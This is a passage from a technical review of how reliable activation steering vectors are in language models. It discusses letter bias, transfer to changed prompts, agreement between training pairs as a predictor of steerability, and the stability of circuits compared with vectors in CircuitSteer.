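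A bias of this kind can push the model the wrong way on half the questions. Suppose adding the vector raises the logit difference by 1 in favor of the intended behavior, but also raises the logit of "B" relative to "A" by 1.5, regardless of which letter expresses the behavior. The total effect is 2.5 when "B" expresses the behavior and −0.5 when "A" does. The average over a balanced test set is still 1, so the vector appears to work.

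Balancing the training pairs controls what goes into the vector, but it can't ensure that adding the vector has the same effect for both letters. Correcting for the unsteered model's letter preference doesn't help either, because the bias is in how much steering changes the score. Reporting the effect separately for each letter would reveal this bias but not fix it.

### Mixed transfer to changed prompts

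To test whether vectors transfer between prompts, Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behavior, such as telling the model that humans were or weren't watching it. They put these in the user's message or in the system message, which sets the model's general instructions. Then they computed a vector with one version of the prompt and applied it with another.

Datasets that were easy to steer with the original prompt usually remained easy after the change. The rank correlation was 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. These correlations depend only on the order of the datasets, so they can be high even if steering weakens on every dataset. Steerability did fall on average, especially in Qwen.

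Two versions of a prompt gave more similar vectors when the unsteered model behaved similarly on both. The rank correlation between the gap in behavior and the cosine of the two vectors was −0.63 in Llama and −0.86 in Qwen. The gap was a much weaker predictor of how well a vector transferred, with correlations of −0.26 and −0.46. As in Nadaf's experiments, similar vectors are only a rough sign of similar effects. The weak tendency for vectors to transfer worse when the gap is larger is inconvenient, because people often want to steer a model toward something it wouldn't normally do.

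The order of the datasets by steerability was also similar in the two models, with a rank correlation of 0.769 on the original prompts. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability depends mostly on the dataset. This could be because some behaviors are harder to steer or because some question sets capture them badly, and the correlation can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Agreement among pairs as a predictor

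*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) is a master's thesis that extends the shorter paper. Braun asked whether the training activations could predict which datasets would be hard to steer. For each of the 36 datasets, Braun built a vector from 250 pairs, measured the cosine similarity between each pair's activation difference and that vector, and tested the vector on 500 other questions.

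Steering had larger average effects and moved fewer questions the wrong way in datasets whose activation differences agreed more. The class-separation score $d'$, which Hundia and colleagues used to choose layers, was also a significant predictor. In the six most steerable datasets, steering raised the logit difference by an average of 2.12 to 3.15, and 9.5% to 22.5% of questions moved the wrong way. In the six least steerable datasets, about half of the questions moved the wrong way.

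The lengths of the vectors show how much the pairs disagree. In the most steerable datasets, a typical difference was about twice as long as the mean difference, which implies a cosine near 0.5 between the two and a value of $r$ near 3. In the least steerable datasets, it was more than four times as long, which implies a cosine below 0.25 and a value of $r$ above 15. The averaging formula predicts that the mean of ten pairs has a cosine with the true mean of about 0.88 for the most steerable datasets and less than 0.63 for the least.

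Braun found that vectors for more steerable datasets stabilized with fewer pairs. This is not separate evidence, because agreement between pairs determines how fast the average stabilizes. For most datasets, the average of 100 pairs had a cosine above 0.9 with the average of 500, and the average of 150 had a cosine above 0.95. The 500 pairs included the smaller sample, which slightly raises the similarity. Allowing for this overlap, the formula with $r = 24$ gives 0.92 and 0.95, so it works well here.

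Vector length may explain part of the link between agreement and effect size. When pairs disagree, more of their differences cancel, which leaves a shorter vector. Steering at strength 1 then changes the activations less, even if the direction is equally good. Length doesn't easily explain why fewer questions move the wrong way when pairs agree more, because lengthening a vector that makes only a small change should increase its effect on each question without reversing it. Scaling every vector to the same length would show how much of the link to effect size depends on direction.

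Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found similar relationships in six newer Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 38 multiple-choice datasets. Across datasets and layers, steerability had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.82 with agreement between pairs, depending on the model. It had a correlation of 0.69 to 0.82 with the signal-to-noise ratio

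$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert\bar{d}\rVert^2}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^+) + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the mean difference and the two traces measure the total spread within the positive and negative activations. Pooled over all the models, the correlation with SNR was 0.74 after they controlled for either the dataset or the layer. Their steerability score is also a slope per unit of strength, so vector length could contribute to these correlations too.

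They also generated artificial activations with a known true direction. SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the mean difference and that direction. This supports using a high SNR as a sign of a well-estimated direction, but only when there is no confound. The noise in their simulation had the same distribution on both sides of the contrast, so more data would average it away. A confound that differed consistently between the two sides would lengthen $\bar{d}$ and raise the SNR while turning $\bar{d}$ away from the true direction.

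### High agreement without better steering

Braun's comparison of seven kinds of training prompt gives a reason not to treat agreement as a goal in itself. The original prompts consist of a question followed by one of its two answers. Others add an instruction to show or avoid the behavior, five worked examples, or both, and some leave out the answer at the end.

When the prompts had an instruction and no appended answer, ten pairs were enough to produce a vector with a cosine above 0.95 with the 500-pair vector in most datasets. By the averaging formula, the difference from a typical single pair then has a cosine of about 0.7 or more with the mean, well above the values for the original kind of prompt. But these vectors didn't steer better. No kind of prompt clearly did best, and with every kind, steering moved 29% to 43% of questions the wrong way.

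A likely explanation is that every positive prompt in a dataset begins with the same instruction and every negative prompt with the opposite one. All the differences then include the effect of that wording, so they agree whether or not they capture the behavior. The test prompts contained no such instructions, so the comparison may also have favored vectors from the original kind of prompt.

### Connections and vectors in *CircuitSteer*

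*CircuitSteer*, released in August 2026, found that steering vectors varied less across resampled prompts than the circuits used to compute them. The method uses sparse autoencoders to split the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B into learned features at four layers. It connects features in consecutive layers of the four if they are active on the same prompts and have similar directions, then keeps the 30 connections most specific to the target behavior. The steering vector at each layer is the average direction of the features in those connections.

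The table compares two random draws of target and contrasting prompts:

| What they compared | Toxicity | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap in connections (Jaccard) | 0.765 | 0.579 |
| Overlap in features (Jaccard) | 0.861 | 0.622 |
| Cosine between steering vectors | 0.898 | 0.969 |
| Reduction in the behavior | 0.175 ± 0.011 | 0.073 ± 0.003 |

Jaccard indices and cosines are on different scales, so the stability of the connections is hard to compare directly with that of the vectors. If two equally large sets of features have a Jaccard index of $J$ and all their directions are perpendicular, the cosine between their averages is $2J/(1+J)$. For toxicity, this gives 0.93, slightly more than the observed 0.898, so the shared features are enough to explain the stable vector. For sycophancy, it gives 0.77, well below the observed 0.969, so the features that differed between the draws must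 have pointed in similar directions.

The agreement was weaker in a wider comparison. Two random draws, apparently the same ones because their effects match, had vectors with an average cosine of only 0.767 with the original sycophancy vector. In another test, the developers kept the target prompts and changed only the contrasting ones:

| Behavior and contrasting prompts | Overlap in connections | Vector cosine with original | Reduction in the behavior |
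|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, original | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.167 |
| Toxicity, new prompts of the same kind | 0.818 | 0.944 | 0.191 |
| Toxicity, general web text | 0.071 | 0.601 | 0.118 |
| Sycophancy, original | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.070 |
| Sycophancy, new prompts of the same kind | 0.200 | 0.446 | 0.014 |
| Sycophancy, general web text | 0.000 | 0.350 | 0.000 |

A toxicity vector with almost entirely different connections still had most of the original effect, but for sycophancy, even switching to new prompts of the same kind removed most of the effect. Using general web text as the contrast failed completely because it lacked the target prompts' multiple-choice format, so the search couldn't isolate features specific to sycophancy. An ordinary mean difference would still produce a vector from this contrast, but the format would probably dominate it, and the failure would be harder to notice.

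These results are only indirect evidence about either family of methods, because the vectors average learned feature directions instead of activation differences, and the search selects connections without patching.

### Direction, layer and effect

Finding the same best layer in a repeated analysis doesn't necessarily show that steering there is reliable. Tan and colleagues steered at every layer and found that layer 13 in Llama and layer 21 in Qwen worked best for many different behaviors. They repeated the sweep on the datasets that were hardest to steer and found the same best layer for almost all of them, so choosing the wrong layer doesn't explain the weak effects. A layer that is best for nearly every behavior is also weak evidence of where any one of them is located. It may instead be a good place to influence any multiple-choice answer.

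Directions can also be similar when the selected layers are far apart. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares vectors from prompts with different cues, each taken from the layer selected for that cue. In Gemma-3 12B, three of the four vectors had pairwise cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.82, although their layers ranged from 12 to 41. The fourth did not align with the others.

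Vectors that point in different directions can still have similar average effects. Braun and colleagues made vectors from the same questions using seven kinds of prompt, and the cosines between them ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Their average effects still rose and fell together across datasets, with many correlations above 0.8. For individual questions, the correlations were much more mixed, and some were negative. Two vectors can therefore have the same average effect on a dataset while helping and harming different questions.
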